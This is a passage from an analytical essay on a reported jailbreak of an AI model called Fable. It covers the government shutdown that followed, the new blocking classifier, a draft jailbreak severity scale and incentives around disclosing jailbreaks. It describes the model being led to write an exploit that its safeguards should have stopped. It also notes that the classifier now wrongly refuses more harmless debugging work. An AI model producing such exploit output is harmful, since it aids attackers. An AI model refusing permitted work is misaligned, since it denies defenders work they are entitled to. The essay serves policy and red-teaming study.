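Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the answers in the report gave an attacker little that was new. But officials were worried about what else the same technique might get Fable to do. Testing that would mean giving Fable code with flaws that Mythos can find and weaker models can't, then asking it to fix the code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no skills unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe a test like this. It also reports that CAISI, the government's testing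 centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That is probably the best evidence against the officials' fear, although it comes through Anthropic's summary.

Anthropic also calls the behaviour in the report "routine defensive cybersecurity work". That description fits the bug fixes better than the exploit. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a list of permitted and blocked uses, which includes exploit development among the high-risk activities Fable's classifiers are meant to block. This exploit may have been harmless, since much weaker models could also write it, but it was still the kind of output the safeguards should have stopped.

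The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for acting. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The company was also suing the Pentagon over the use of its models in autonomous weapons, though Sacks denied any connection.

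Neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published the report, so readers can't check how often the technique worked, how hard the planted flaws were to find, or how much of the work the researchers did themselves. The government hasn't released its own technical analysis either. A group of security professionals wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking him to lift the controls and have the analysis behind them re-examined. Outsiders also don't know what the five other companies told officials. CNAS refers to reports that several companies had jailbroken Fable, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one jailbreak.

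### The new classifier and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

That arrangement makes sense if the aim is to hold back skills that Opus 4.8 lacks, but it does much less to prevent the result that alarmed officials. By Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws and write the same exploit, so someone who repeated the Amazon test might get similar help from the older model.

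The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Most users lose little from each mistake, because they still get an answer. Defenders who chose Fable because it can repair flaws that Opus 4.8 can't lose more. Anthropic lists debugging and repairing simple or already identified flaws as benign uses that it doesn't intend to block, and those are close to what the Amazon researchers asked for.

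Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. The rise in false alarms supports her second prediction. The first is harder to judge because the 99% figure covers only one known technique. As with the repairs to KataGo, a fairer test would let new attackers look for a variation that still works.

Anthropic needed about two and a half weeks to train the classifier, agree on it with the government and bring Fable back. When officials demanded action within 90 minutes on the Friday afternoon, the company could have complied only by withdrawing the model.

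### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. To fill that gap, Anthropic published a draft scale with its partners' help after Fable's return, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Its five levels are none (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

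Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single software flaw | The technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | The jailbreak works on the first or second try |
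| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

The first axis, capability gain, depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while the third, ease of weaponization, depends on how much expertise in prompting language models the attacker needs. If a jailbroken model produces a hundred supposed flaws and an expert has to work out which five are real, the capability gain is lower, because the attacker still needs the expert.

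Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can't lower that level, but they might raise it if the jailbreak produced one extremely dangerous result, if nobody could fix it soon, or if an attacker could combine it with other known weaknesses.

If the capability gain is zero, assessors stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Without this rule, a jailbreak that is public, easy to use and effective on every kind of task would get a high total score, even if it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from a free scanner. Adding scores still causes this problem when the gain is just above zero. If every axis ran from 0 to 4, a public, easy and broad jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 would total 13. A jailbreak that helped a skilled attacker find one devastating flaw, after a lot of work and by a secret method, could total only 4. Assessors would have to use their power to raise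 the second score.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in a logging program that a huge number of other programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021. In the example, someone jailbreaks an imaginary AI model and gets it to find the flaw.

Suppose first that this happens in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The capability gain is large, because the attacker learns of a way into computers all over the world that defenders don't know about. The technique might score zero for breadth if it can find only this flaw. But Anthropic gives a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as an example of a result that could by itself justify raising the level.

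Suppose that someone jailbreaks a model today and gets exactly the same answer. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, scoring stops, and the level is CJS-0. How easy the jailbreak is and how many people know about it don't affect the score.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers whether jailbreaks need an equivalent of CVSS, the standard score for software flaws. A flaw's basic CVSS score describes the flaw itself and doesn't fall as tools improve. Log4Shell received the maximum score of 10 in 2021 and still has it. That makes sense because an unpatched computer is as exposed now as it was then. A jailbreak score measures how much a model adds to what attackers already have, so it can fall as their other tools improve.

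Anthropic's approach seems right on that question, and the Amazon finding would probably rate CJS-0 under it, given the tests on weaker models. But if a rival released an equally capable model with almost no safeguards, a serious jailbreak of Fable would immediately drop to CJS-0, even though the world had become more dangerous. Each company could cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason not to hurry its own repairs. Assessors would also have to agree on whether a rival's model counts as an existing tool if an attacker must jailbreak it too.

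The rule for zero also gives the first axis, capability gain, far more weight than the other three. A company that scores it at zero never has to score the others, and the ban on lowering the final level doesn't help if the first judgement was too generous. An independent assessor would be most useful at this step.

### The rival scale from CNAS

CNAS had proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. *Universality* is how many requests a jailbreak works on, within one field or across several. *Depth* depends on whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task by an agent. *Unlocks* is how dangerous the resulting information or behaviour is. *Diffusion* is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

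Three of these are close to Anthropic's. Unlocks resembles capability gain, and CNAS also places already available abilities at the low end of its scale. Universality resembles breadth, but Anthropic's CJS scale covers only cyberattacks, so a technique would not score higher for also producing instructions for a biological weapon. Diffusion resembles discoverability.

Anthropic's draft has no direct counterpart to CNAS's depth axis, which would have been useful for Fable. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable worked on single requests within hours and produced some steps of longer tasks after about two more days. On the CNAS scale, the jailbreak would have moved up the depth axis during that time. Anthropic's draft scores the effort needed to turn a jailbreak into an attack, which CNAS doesn't treat separately.

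The Amazon finding would rate low on CNAS's unlocks axis, because the answers were already available from other models, but high on diffusion, because news reports have since spread the wording. CNAS has no rule for stopping at zero and no formula for combining the axes, so officials would see both facts and have to decide how much each one matters. Anthropic's scale would give them a single number that leaves out how far the wording has spread.

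A larger difference is who does the scoring. Anthropic proposes to use its scale to decide how quickly it should respond to a new jailbreak. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process that receives reports, reproduces the attacks, tries them on other companies' models and assesses the risk. Depending on the result, the government would then ask for a patch, limit access to verified users or, in the most serious cases, close the model to the public. In June, such a process would have compared Fable with other models before the government chose a response, whereas Anthropic ended up making that comparison itself.

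But the government's testers would need to work fast, because a week of careful assessment could be too long if a jailbreak really did give the public the skills of Mythos. Briefly suspending the particular behaviour, with a deadline for the assessment, might have been a reasonable compromise. It would have required a safeguard that Anthropic could tighten within hours and a willingness to accept many false alarms for a few days.

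### What the shutdown does to incentives

Allowing outside tests is now riskier for a company. Before June, a tester's finding might have embarrassed the provider or delayed a release. The Amazon report led to Anthropic losing a product it had offered to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic warned that the same standard, applied to every company, would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no provider can make a model that resists every jailbreak. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model.

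The simplest defence would be to keep findings private. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) quote the non-disclosure agreement for Anthropic's model safety bounty, which forbids participants from revealing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without consent. They say OpenAI's agreement is similarly broad. Such agreements could stop a tester from warning the government or another company whose model has the same weakness.

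Companies also have reason to play down what testers find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished standards, and like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Lawyers add to the pressure because a written record of a known risk could help someone who later sues the company. A possible shutdown gives companies even more reason to avoid a high severity score.

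Testers' incentives have changed too. Someone who finds a minor flaw may hesitate to report it if defenders could lose a tool they rely on. A company might also be tempted to take a rival's flaw straight to the government. There is no good evidence that rivalry motivated Amazon, which had a lot to lose as a major investor. But officials who receive a report could ask whether the finder followed coordinated disclosure and told the maker first.

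After the episode, Anthropic also promised to set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock and to begin protecting users as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards so that officials can test them independently. It also promised earlier and wider access before release to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security.

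The clearest gain for outsiders is a new HackerOne programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast this with the closed bounty for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers. Since those dangers are hardly less severe, they attribute the difference to outside pressure.

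Their explanation is persuasive, because Anthropic announced the new programme on the day the government lifted the controls. It's also a little discouraging, since it suggests that other companies may not open similar programmes until they have a crisis of their own. Finding a serious jailbreak can take days, and the programme pays nothing, which may put off skilled people. Researchers who want to be paid still have to accept the secrecy that a bounty requires.

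The evidence so far doesn't show that companies as a whole have become warier. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its launch, but apparently no order like the one against Fable followed. An official had told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British institute, but no published evidence ties that decision to the events of June.

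If the government's source is right, a quick pause would have prevented the June order, even though the flaw was minor by most outside accounts. A company that can reproduce a reported jailbreak within hours and test it on other models has a better chance of persuading officials that no pause is necessary. This takes staff, computing power and good relations with testers, so a company that shuts testers out would be less prepared for the next report.

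### Evidence since July

Anthropic does not appear to have published any results from the HackerOne programme, such as the number of reports, their severity levels or the time taken to fix them. Those figures would show whether open reporting brings in serious findings that the closed bounties miss. They would also show how Anthropic applies its severity scale, and whether most reports are rated CJS-0.

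In tests in July, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are stronger than most. But they looked for broad jailbreaks by combining known techniques, so their results are weaker evidence about narrow ones like Amazon's.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed the draft scale in August and asked other developers to help extend it to other catastrophic risks. They also want an independent expert to hear appeals against companies' severity scores. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to sign off on the decision and include it in published statistics. Testers could then challenge a score of zero, which would address the weakness in the first axis.

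*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that on 10 November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The forum may have built on Anthropic's draft, and the forum's backing could bring in companies reluctant to adopt a competitor's scale. Several groups could test any such scale by separately scoring the same jailbreaks, without knowing whose model each one had broken. The Amazon finding would be a good first case if Amazon released the report to those groups.
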